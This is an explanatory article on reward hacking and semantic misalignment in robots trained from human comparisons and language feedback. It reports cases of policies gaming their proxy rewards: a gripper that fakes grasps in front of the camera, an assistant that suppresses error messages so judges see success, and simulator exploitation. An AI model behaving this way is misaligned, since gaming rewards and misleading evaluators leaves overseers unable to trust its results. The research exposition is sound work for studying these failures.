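# Reward hacking and semantic misalignment in robots trained from human preferences and language feedback

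## How robot policies are trained from comparisons, rewards and language

Robot learning from human feedback is a group of methods in which people train a robot by judging its behaviour instead of programming each movement. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one, or says in words what the robot should do or change. Software converts those judgements into a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the score. The methods suit tasks that people can recognize when done well but cannot easily write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. The score only approximates what the person wanted, so a robot can raise it while leaving the task undone or doing a different one.

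Take a robot arm at a table with a cube and two bowls, and a person who wants the cube in the left bowl. That wish is the *intended task*, whether or not any score captures it. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles) into what it does next (a small movement of the arm, a closing of the gripper). One run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of observations and actions. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that the return becomes

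r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the reward is 1 when the cube lands in the left bowl and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.99. Landing the cube at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, and landing it at step 100 gives about 0.37. The reward therefore favours speed, although the person never asked for it. The reward is also the same whether or not the arm knocks over a glass on the way. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return under the reward as written.

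A simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can compute a *ground-truth reward*, which experimenters use as their measure of the intended task. A real robot has cameras and joint sensors instead. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on real robots typically depends on people who label each attempt by hand, or on hand-written reward functions that engineers tune through long trial and error. A *reward model* is a learned function that takes over this work by scoring the robot's behaviour. The *proxy reward* is whatever score the policy trains on, whether learned or hand-written.

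### The training loop

First, the system runs the current policy and records what happens. At the start, the policy may act at random, or it may already have some skill from copying demonstrations. For the cube task, the recordings might show the arm missing the cube, nudging it or, in a few cases, grasping it by luck.

People then give feedback on the recordings. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Raters could choose one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, which removed the pair from the dataset. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. To decide which pairs to show, the researchers trained several copies of the reward model and picked the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this made the results worse.

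The system then fits a reward model to the answers collected so far. This model makes it possible to use a small number of human judgments to train a policy that may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the simulated robot tasks used 700 human comparisons each.

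The system now optimizes the policy against the reward model, which scores each new trajectory without human involvement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) includes in its general account an optional penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Physical robots often need a different optimizer, because the standard algorithms require too many trials. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour when given the score that behaviour had earned. At run time, they gave the policy a high score.

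Then the loop either repeats or stops. The improved policy reaches situations that the earlier clips did not contain, such as a firm grip on the cube or a hand held over the bowl, and the reward model has not yet been trained to score them. This difference between the behaviour a reward model was trained on and the behaviour it later scores is called *distribution shift*, and the usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons. Christiano and colleagues recorded clips, collected comparisons and fitted the reward model in parallel, and found that feedback gathered during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Torne and colleagues fixed the number of rounds beforehand and kept the last policy.

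### From a choice between clips to a score

A choice between two clips is not a number, so fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the returns that the reward model assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

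Suppose the first clip, in which the arm lifts the cube, has a return of 2, and the second, in which it only touches the cube, has a return of 1. The model predicts that people will pick the first clip with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73, or about 73 times in 100. Returns of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

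Fitting means changing the network's parameters until its predictions match the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the person chose. If the person picked the clip with return 2, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picked the other clip, the penalty is 1.31, and fitting pushes the two returns closer together or reverses their order. To account for human mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the prediction in the example from 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however far apart the returns are.

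The method does not fix the zero point of the reward, but this does little harm, and the 2017 system rescaled its rewards to an average of zero. A more serious limit is that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. If the preferred clip shows a faster, smoother motion and also has a brighter background, the choice is consistent with a preference for speed, smoothness or brightness. The background in this example is a *spurious feature*, which accompanied the preferred behaviour in the data but was not why the person preferred it. The formula has no term for the person's reason, and much of the work on language feedback is an attempt to supply one.

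Experimenters often replace human raters with a simulated one that always picks the clip with the higher ground-truth reward, because this is cheap and removes human error from the test.

### How language enters

Language most often serves as an instruction. The reward model receives a sentence along with the video, and its score should depend on both. For example, a video of a cube dropping into the left bowl should score high for "put the cube in the left bowl" and low for "put the cube in the right bowl." Lee and colleagues built such a reward model from a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input. It scores progress on the instruction from 1 to 5, based on video of the whole attempt.

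People can also use language to specify the basis of a comparison. Torne and colleagues let people name the qualities on which they were comparing two trajectories, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner for each. A fast, rough placement can then win on speed and lose on carefulness, a difference that a single overall vote would hide. The reward model takes the name of the quality as an input and applies the Bradley-Terry formula once per quality. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the resulting policies beat those trained from success labels or overall votes by 38 percentage points.

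A language correction needs only one trajectory. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a robot arm and says something like "move farther from the stove". The system uses two encoders, one for trajectories and one for sentences, already trained so that adding a sentence's vector to a trajectory's vector gives the vector of a trajectory changed as the sentence describes. The system records that the person prefers this imaginary trajectory to the original. It also infers that the person prefers it to the trajectories that other corrections would have produced, since the person could have mentioned speed or height but chose the stove. In a study with human users, this method earned subjective scores 23.9% higher than ordinary comparisons did and took 11.3% less time. It requires an earlier round of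 data collection, in which every pair of trajectories needs a sentence describing how they differ. In *From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead translates free-text comments into labels for individual states, and the reward model trains on those labels.

Some corrections bypass the reward. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) applies a short written correction to a robot policy without retraining it. After the researchers moved the robot's base, the policy missed most of its grasps in several pick-and-place runs, succeeding in at most 2 of 10 trials in each. One correction per run, which took 40 to 80 seconds to write, raised success to 10 out of 10 in each of these runs with the same object. Corrections did not help the policy fold a shirt or stack boxes, tasks in which it never got beyond the first step.

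A person can also give a reason for a choice, such as that one clip is better "because it avoids collisions". *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) keeps this reason separate from the instruction, which names the task. The reason identifies the feature that decided a particular comparison, which the choice alone does not show.

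Finally, a language model can turn a request into reward code. In Srivastava, Wang and colleagues' *ROSETTA*, a person who had watched a robot move a ball complained, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The system wrote a line that subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeds 0.02. This approach doesn't require fitting a reward model, and an engineer can read the code. But the person didn't specify a speed limit, so the 0.02 threshold had to come from somewhere else.

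### Reward hacking, semantic misalignment and two other failures

*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the intended task. For example, if an engineer rewards the arm for shrinking the distance between the cube and the left bowl, the arm could drag the bowl across the table until it touches the cube. The distance falls almost to zero, but the cube never goes in. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. The threshold for poor performance is a matter of choice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets it at the true reward of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task, and counts only policies that end up below it. That test can be too lenient for robots. If the true reward counts only completed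 tasks, a policy that completes more of them but also produces a new kind of harmful failure would not count as reward hacking.

*Semantic misalignment* occurs when a robot competently does something other than what a person's words or choices meant. For example, a robot arm told to put a cube in the left bowl might lift it cleanly but place it in the bowl on the right. The error can be subtler than a wrong object or place. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips. In that paper, alignment concerns whether a robot should do something, as opposed to whether it could.

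Reward hacking and semantic misalignment overlap, but they are not the same. Both terms apply if a reward model scores the right-bowl video highly and training makes that outcome more frequent. A policy that learned only by copying demonstrations can still misread an instruction, which is semantic misalignment but not reward hacking, because the training used no reward.

Researchers mostly use narrower names for semantic misalignment. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, count *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name and the requested task fails. *ARS* (2026) tests reward systems on "semantic mismatches", which are videos paired with an instruction that refers to the other visible object. Srivastava and colleagues have experts rate "semantic match", the agreement between the goal in the reward code and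 the goal in the person's request. They keep this rating separate from the success rate because a robot can achieve the goal in the code even when the person meant something else. Hwang and colleagues use "causal confusion" for a reward model's reliance on spurious features. The word "misalignment" is also used inconsistently. For example, *What Can One Sentence Fix?* labels missed grasps "execution misalignment", although a missed grasp is ordinarily a failure of skill.

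An arm that drops the cube or freezes above the table is merely incompetent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a simulated example, an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a policy a better model of its surroundings should reduce incompetence, but could make matters worse if the policy plans towards the wrong goal, because it would reach that goal more reliably.

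*Goal misgeneralization* is harder to identify because the policy acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. The reward is correct, but the policy learns a different goal that happened to agree with it during training. The sphere agent had trained beside an expert that always took the correct route, and it learned to follow its partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong route, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the repeated penalties. In the tabletop task, suppose the left bowl was blue in every training run and the reward correctly checked for the left bowl. A policy that had learned to choose the blue bowl would go wrong when the bowls were swapped.

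On video, that failure looks the same as one caused by a faulty reward. Scoring the bad trajectory with the training reward distinguishes the two. The sphere agent's wrong route earned negative reward, so the reward was sound and the policy had generalized badly. If the wrong bowl scored high, the reward would be at fault. Both faults can occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

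A learned reward complicates the test slightly, because the reward model can generalize badly. Even if the person chose correctly every time, the reward model may have fitted those choices with a spurious feature. A policy that exploits the resulting wrong score is hacking its reward, since the human feedback was right. The fault is called *reward misidentification* when the reward model also predicts held-out comparisons well, so that the ordinary accuracy check doesn't detect it.

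## A gripper that only appeared to hold the object

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, and the people judging the clips mistook this for a grasp. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes the incident.

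The training loop was standard. Most of the judges in the paper's experiments were contractors, who read one or two sentences about the task and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips over 30 minutes to 5 hours. The post's main example is a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. The post doesn't give these figures for the grasping robot.

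A camera image shows an object's horizontal and vertical position, but a viewer has to infer its distance from cues such as size, shadow and overlap. A gripper hovering in front of an object can therefore look much like one closed around it. The false grasp was probably also easier to learn, because it only requires lining up the gripper with the object in the image, while a real grasp also requires reaching the right depth and closing the fingers at the right moment. This was a clear case of reward hacking, since the policy earned a high proxy reward without moving the object. It would have earned no reward under a ground-truth reward that checked for contact.

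OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. According to the post, this solved the particular problem. The fix was simple, but it depended on somebody noticing the false grasp and working out which cue the judges lacked.

### Why fresh comparisons were not enough

Christiano and colleagues recommended collecting feedback throughout training after they tested collecting it all at the start and then keeping the reward model fixed. In the video game Pong, the fixed reward model sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. Because the early clips came from a policy that could barely play, the reward model learned only part of what makes play good.

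Fresh feedback deals with distribution shift, but the gripper's problem was that the judges preferred the false grasp. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly, on old clips and new ones, would have rewarded it. Another round of comparisons would have shown the judges more clips of a gripper in front of an object, and they would have voted for those too.

Casper and colleagues classify the case as *partial observability*, meaning that the judge's view leaves out something that matters. They consider this problem tractable with better methods. They list as a separate, fundamental limitation that people can be misled and that training on their approval rewards misleading them. The gripper seems to fit both categories, because the missing depth information made a false grasp possible and training on approval rewarded it.

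### A theory of judges who see part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training produces when the judge's view is incomplete. Let s be everything that happens in a trial and G(s) its true return. The judge sees only a clip and forms a belief about what might have happened, such as a 90% chance of a real grasp and a 10% chance of a false one. The judge then values the clip at the average return under that belief, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs(s), the return as it looks to the observer.

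The judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G, but the training software treats these choices as if the judge saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect the policy. Training then maximizes J_obs(π), the average return of a policy π as the judge sees it, rather than J(π), its average true return. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same clip and that people choose according to the formula. Lang and colleagues admit that the second assumption is false, but they regard it as optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad.

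The judge can err in two directions, and each has its own measure:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over a policy's trials gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Both failures are defined by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when, compared with the reference, the judge overestimates it more (higher Ē⁺) and it also looks better (higher J_obs). The definition does not require intent to deceive.

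*Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference, so the judge underestimates it less, but also a lower J, so the real result is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning, but instead spends the whole hour explaining the old work in detail, which leaves the adviser better informed but makes the meeting less useful. A robot would overjustify if it held every cup up to the camera for several seconds to prove that it had a grip, when the person wanted the table cleared quickly.

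Their main theorem is that whenever training on J_obs picks a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not maximize J_obs, the chosen policy must show at least one of these failures. The argument is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

The chosen policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left-hand side is larger. The right-hand side must then be larger too, which means that Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. If Ē⁺ is higher, the policy is deceptively inflating its performance, and if Ē⁻ is lower, it is overjustifying.

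Lang and colleagues illustrate both with a software assistant whose judge reads only a log. If the judge seldom suspects hidden errors, the assistant learns to suppress error messages when an installation fails. If the judge distrusts a silent log, the assistant learns to print long reports that the judge would rather not read. When they trained policies on both examples with a simulated judge, the policies switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

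### Why the false grasp wins

In an invented example, policy A grasps the object in 70% of trials and visibly misses in the other 30%. Policy B never grasps the object but always places the gripper so that the object looks held. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Real and false grasps look the same from the front camera, and when the object looks held, the judge accepts it as a real grasp with probability 0.9.

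| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a real grasp | 70% | 0% |
| Trials that look like a grasp | 70% | 100% |
| True average return, J | 0.70 | 0 |
| Average return as the judge sees it, J_obs | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| Average overestimation, Ē⁺ | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average underestimation, Ē⁻ | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0 |

Training picks B, which is useless. B shows deceptive inflation relative to A, because both its overestimation and its apparent return are higher. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the judge slightly underestimates A's real grasps and never underestimates B. The overjustification label fits poorly, since B gives the judge no accurate information, but the formal definition depends only on the errors and the returns.

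The preference for B would be hard to notice in individual comparisons. In 70% of pairs, A's clip shows a real grasp that looks just like B's false one, and the judge picks at random. In the other 30%, A visibly misses, and the judge picks B with probability exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.71. Overall, B wins about 56% of the time, a modest lead that still causes optimization to favor B.

A more sceptical judge would not help. If the judge assigns probability p to the object being held when it looks held, A appears to be worth 0.7p and B appears to be worth p, so B scores higher for any p above zero. Real and false grasps produce the same image, so doubt lowers their value equally, and the policy that produces that image more often scores higher.

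The judge's figure of 0.9 may have been reasonable at first. Early in training, most images that appeared to show a held object might really have come from grasps, and the figure became wrong when the policy changed. Lang and colleagues note that a judge who knew exactly which policy was running and reasoned perfectly would not make this error on average. Such a judge would give B's clips no credit, but nobody evaluating a policy in training has that knowledge.

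White lines make the two images different. Suppose the judge then still believes real grasps with probability 0.9 but false ones with only 0.05. B's apparent return drops to 0.05, below A's 0.63, so A wins.

### Correcting for what the judge believes

If designers cannot improve the view, they could try to account for the judge's beliefs when fitting the reward model. Suppose they know that the judge believes held-looking images with probability 0.9. From the judge's choices, they learn that such an image is worth 0.9 more than a visible miss. Writing g for the value of a real grasp and f for the value of a false one, both measured relative to a miss, they have

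0.9g + 0.1f = 0.9

The intended answer is g = 1 and f = 0. But g = 0 and f = 9 fits just as well, and a policy trained on those values would learn to fake every grasp. Further front-camera comparisons cannot separate the two answers. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, which is any change to the returns that, for every possible clip, averages to zero under the judge's belief about that clip.

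In settings without ambiguity, knowing the judge's beliefs is enough to recover the true return up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four versions of the software example. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. The theory had predicted ambiguity in the fourth version and in one of the three successes. Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

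The correction requires a probability for every course of events that could lie behind every clip, which nobody could write down for a real robot. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of features, such as "the object is in the gripper". The return is a sum over these features, each weighted by how strongly it is present and how much the person values it. The judge computes the same sum using the features he or she believes are present. If the designers know that a judge believed the 2017 hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

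This way of describing beliefs also shows which extra clips would help. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person reviews four blocks of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one, so a reward that favours vulnerabilities is consistent with all of the feedback. Adding a fifth block, in which the reviewer does spot a vulnerability, rules out that reward, even though the reviewer still misreads the earlier block. For the gripper, the equivalent would be a single clip of a false grasp filmed from the side. The judge would recognize the false grasp and rate it no better than a miss, which gives f = 0 and therefore g = 1, even if the judge still misread the front view.

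The general condition is that adding and scaling the combinations of features the judge perceives can reproduce every combination that occurs. In particular, the judge must sometimes notice each kind of fault that matters. Designers also need to know what the judge believes. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to represent what happened, and a handicapped version of it to represent what the judge thinks happened. The handicapped version could be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They call this step speculative and ran no experiments on it. The approach also assumes that the reward model has access to the features that matter, which was not true for the feeding robot in the next case.

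### Policies trained inside a learned video simulator

A related failure occurs when the video itself is wrong. Practising on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, so some researchers train policies inside a *world model*, a network that uses recent camera frames and the robot's next actions to generate video of what would happen. The policy acts on the generated frames, and another learned component classifies the attempt as a success or failure.

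In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm this way to push a cube into a dustpan. Such simulators tend to show success when the real robot would narrowly miss, so they trained theirs on near-misses as well as successes, with roughly 50 of each per task. On another real-robot task, leaving out the near-misses cut the share of generated videos with the correct outcome from 90% to 54%. They also added a small network that predicts success from the simulator's internal representation of the video, and found it more accurate than asking a vision-language model to judge the frames. On the cube task, its predictions matched the real outcome in 78% of 50 test clips.

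After the first round of training, the policy had learned poor behaviour, such as moving in front of the cube. The simulator did not model that motion accurately, so the policy could earn reward in simulation for behaviour that did not work on the real table. Liu and colleagues ran this policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the simulator's training data, retrained the simulator, and trained the policy again inside it. The second policy pushed the cube more precisely.

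In physical tests, the original policy succeeded in 8 of 30 trials, the first retrained policy in 12 and the second in 16. With so few trials, the increase from 12 to 16 could easily be due to chance, though the increase from 8 to 16 is more convincing. The first retrained policy beat the original despite its reward hacking, so its behaviour would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, applied to success rates. Liu and colleagues describe the behaviour only from example videos and do not report how often it occurred.

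In 2017, the physics simulator correctly computed that the gripper had missed, but the human judges misread the picture. In the cube task, the generated events were themselves unreliable, so a judge who saw the generated scene clearly from every angle could still approve an attempt that would fail on the real table. Adding white lines would not help. New data helps more here, because a new recording from the real robot contains the outcome that was simulated incorrectly, whereas a new human comparison of a false grasp repeats the judge's error.

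In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat such mismatches between generated and real outcomes as unavoidable and try to limit how far a policy can exploit them. They identify two causes. The simulator generates each stretch of video from frames it has already generated, so small errors grow. And as the policy improves, its actions drift away from those in the simulator's training data.

WoVR slows the growth of errors by always giving the simulator the trial's first real frame along with the most recent frames, which keeps objects from drifting or vanishing. It also starts some practice runs from recorded moments just before the base policy typically fails, so the simulator does not have to generate everything before them. To deal with the drift in actions, Jiang and colleagues pause after a first stage of training, record the improved policy in its real target environment, and retrain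 the simulator on those recordings.

They tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks whose physics engine stood in for the real world. Starting from policies that had learned from one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Spending the same number of recorded trials on ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 44.6%. A further test on two of the four task groups separated the effect of retraining on the improved policy from the effect of simply having more data:

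| Recordings used to train the simulator | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

The extra thousand recordings raised success by 1.7 points when they came from the original policy and by 6.7 points when they came from the improved one. The training curves suggest a reason for the difference. Before the retraining, success in the learned simulator could keep rising while success in the benchmark lagged behind, as would be expected if the policy was learning to exploit the simulator's errors. After the retraining, the two curves agreed more closely. However, most of the improvement over the starting policies, which averaged 50.0% on these tasks, came before any retraining.

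WoVR also raised average success over three tasks on physical robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm. To save effort, Jiang and colleagues skipped the retraining step in these tests and trained the simulator on recordings from several saved versions of the starting policy. The real-robot gains are therefore evidence for the steadier simulator and the later starting points, but not for retraining on the improved policy's own behaviour, which is supported by the benchmark and the cube task.

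## An assistive feeding robot that moved behind the patient's head

A robot can also fail when every clip is judged correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to feed a patient, using comparisons from a judge that had full information and made no mistakes. The arm learned to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, even though the reward model agreed with the judge on 97.6% of comparisons it had not trained on.

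Earlier papers had mentioned failures like this in passing. This paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023, was an early systematic study of them. It uses the term *reward misidentification* for when a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons, but a policy that optimizes it performs poorly by the ground-truth reward.

### Three tasks and a perfect judge

The paper's three main tasks all run in simulation. In the reaching task, a two-jointed robot arm must bring its tip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot arm must bring a spoon carrying pieces of food to a patient's mouth. In the scratching task, a robot arm must scratch an itch on a patient's arm by touching the right spot and moving the point of contact at least a minimum distance, without pressing too hard.

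Each task has a ground-truth reward. For reaching, it is the negative of the distance between tip and target, minus a penalty for large motor commands. The feeding reward also counts food that lands in the mouth or on the floor, and penalizes things like pressing on the patient.

Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the ground-truth reward, then recorded 324 trajectories from it with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. They compared all 52,326 pairs of trajectories and labeled the one with the higher ground-truth reward in each pair as preferred. They fitted a small neural network to these preferences and used it as the reward to train a new policy for a million steps. For the test set, they made 60 more trajectories in the same way and compared all 1,770 pairs.

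| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A low success rate could have other causes, so the researchers ruled them out. The reward model's high test accuracy meant that it had not simply memorized its training comparisons. The last column shows that the same learning algorithm could do each task when given a correct reward. Finally, the researchers used the learned reward to score both policies. In feeding, the failing policy received an average return of 277 and the successful one only 124. The failing policy also scored higher in reaching and scratching. The failures therefore came from the learned reward rather than the learning algorithm.

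That last check can also show that the reward is not at fault. On a fourth task, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward, the policy trained on 52,326 comparisons also did badly. But the learned reward scored the expert policy at 816 and the failing one at 191, so the optimizer had failed to find behaviour that the reward model would have scored highly. The paper attributes the sounder reward to the task's simplicity, since the ground-truth reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

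### Distance with the wrong sign

Among the inputs to the feeding reward model was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The ground-truth reward penalizes the distance between them, which is never negative. The reward model learned something closer to a penalty on *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In an invented example, each score loses one point for every 10 cm:

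| Spoon position | Score from distance | Score from signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −3 | −3 |
| 10 cm in front | −1 | −1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −2 | +2 |

The two scores are identical in front of the mouth. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both give a probability of 0.73 that the judge will choose the mouth over a position 10 cm in front of it. No number of comparisons among such positions can favour one score over the other. For a choice between the spoon 20 cm behind the mouth, which is behind the head, and the spoon at the mouth, the correct score gives a probability of 0.12 that the judge would prefer the spoon behind the head, while the signed score gives 0.88. A robot that holds the spoon behind the head receives the mistaken bonus at every step for the rest of the trial.

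The real data were less clear-cut than this. In successful trials, the robot approached from the front, and low-reward states were far more common in front of the mouth than behind it. To see what the reward model had learned, Tien and colleagues measured how its score responded to small changes in each input. The score kept rising at a nearly constant rate as the spoon moved toward the mouth and then past it. A correct reward would have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth.

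The test set could not expose the error because it came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training data. An accuracy of 97.6% leaves about 42 wrong answers out of 1,770, and the overall figure does not show which behaviours they involve. Attaching a reason to each comparison, as Hwang and colleagues do, might not have helped. The reason "the spoon is closer to the mouth" refers to the right feature, but it fits both scores as long as the spoon stays in front of the head.

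The reaching robot failed differently, by folding its arm and spinning. Its reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also gave a slight bonus for joint speed, because faster movement was weakly correlated with higher reward in the training data. If the bonus is 0.1 points per unit of speed, a joint moving at speed 1 gains only 0.1 points, but one spinning at speed 100 gains 10, which can outweigh the reward lost by missing the target. The scratching robot combined both problems. It made the signed-distance error, and its reward model gave too much weight to two of the arm's joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

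### Which changes helped and which made things worse

Joint speed is a *distractor feature*, an input that plays no part in the ground-truth reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such inputs from the reaching task, performance improved dramatically, and it fell almost linearly with the number they left in. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, where the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input the reward model needs.

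More comparisons helped a little. The researchers repeated the experiment with 780 and 7,140 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Trajectories | Reaching success | Feeding success | Scratching success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 40 | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 120 | 5% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 324 | 10% | 60% | 1.3% |

The number of comparisons grew 67-fold, but the number of trajectories grew only eightfold, and all of them came from the same kinds of policy. Most of the extra comparisons re-paired behaviour already in the dataset, so the headline figure of 52,326 makes the evidence seem much broader than 324 recordings. For reaching, the largest dataset produced the worst average ground-truth return, −42.7 against −13.3 for the smallest, although slightly more trials succeeded.

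Tien and colleagues also tested four imperfect judges. The first chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The second gave more weight to the end of a trajectory than to its beginning, the third skipped any pair in which both trajectories were bad, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policy performance fell sharply, while the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. In some of these runs, the Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. The judge that skipped bad pairs mislabelled none, but the reward model then had less information about how bad behaviours compare with each other. With both of these judges, test accuracy was at least as high as with the perfect judge.

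To see how this could happen, the researchers measured the distance between each learned reward and the ground truth with EPIC, a metric designed to ignore differences that cannot change which policy is best. The result depends on which behaviour the two rewards are compared on, so they calculated it twice. They did the same for reward networks of different sizes:

| Reward model | Distance from ground truth on the training behaviour | Distance on behaviour during policy training |
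|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In each pair, the reward model that looked better on the training behaviour was worse on the behaviour that the policy produced. A developer who chose between them by held-out error could easily pick the wrong one. *STARC* (2023) offers distances with a stronger guarantee, since they bound worst-case performance from above and below. But all of these distances require the ground-truth reward, which is unavailable on a real robot.

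A larger network did not reliably improve the policy either. In the feeding task with the largest dataset, performance rose steadily with network size. In the reaching task, performance rose as the network grew but then fell below that of the smallest network, and with small datasets larger networks did worse.

### A reward model that could not see the food

Success fell the most when information was withheld from the feeding reward model. When the model had all the relevant inputs, the resulting policy succeeded in 97% of trials. When the inputs left out what happened to the food, success fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way.

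Even without seeing the food, a policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the ground-truth reward, because that reward gave it indirect information about which movements caused spills. The 2017 gripper failed because its judges lacked depth information. Here the judge had information about where the food went, but none of the reward model's inputs captured this. The reward model therefore put too much weight on distance to the mouth and on irrelevant joint angles and motor commands.

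The 97% in this experiment is much higher than the 60% in the main one, even though both reward models had all the relevant inputs. The paper does not explain the difference. A larger reward network is the likely reason, because the paper reports the same amount of distribution shift, to three decimal places, for the 97% run and for a feeding run with a larger network. If so, the feeding failure depended partly on network size, an ordinary design choice, and was easier to fix than the main result suggests.

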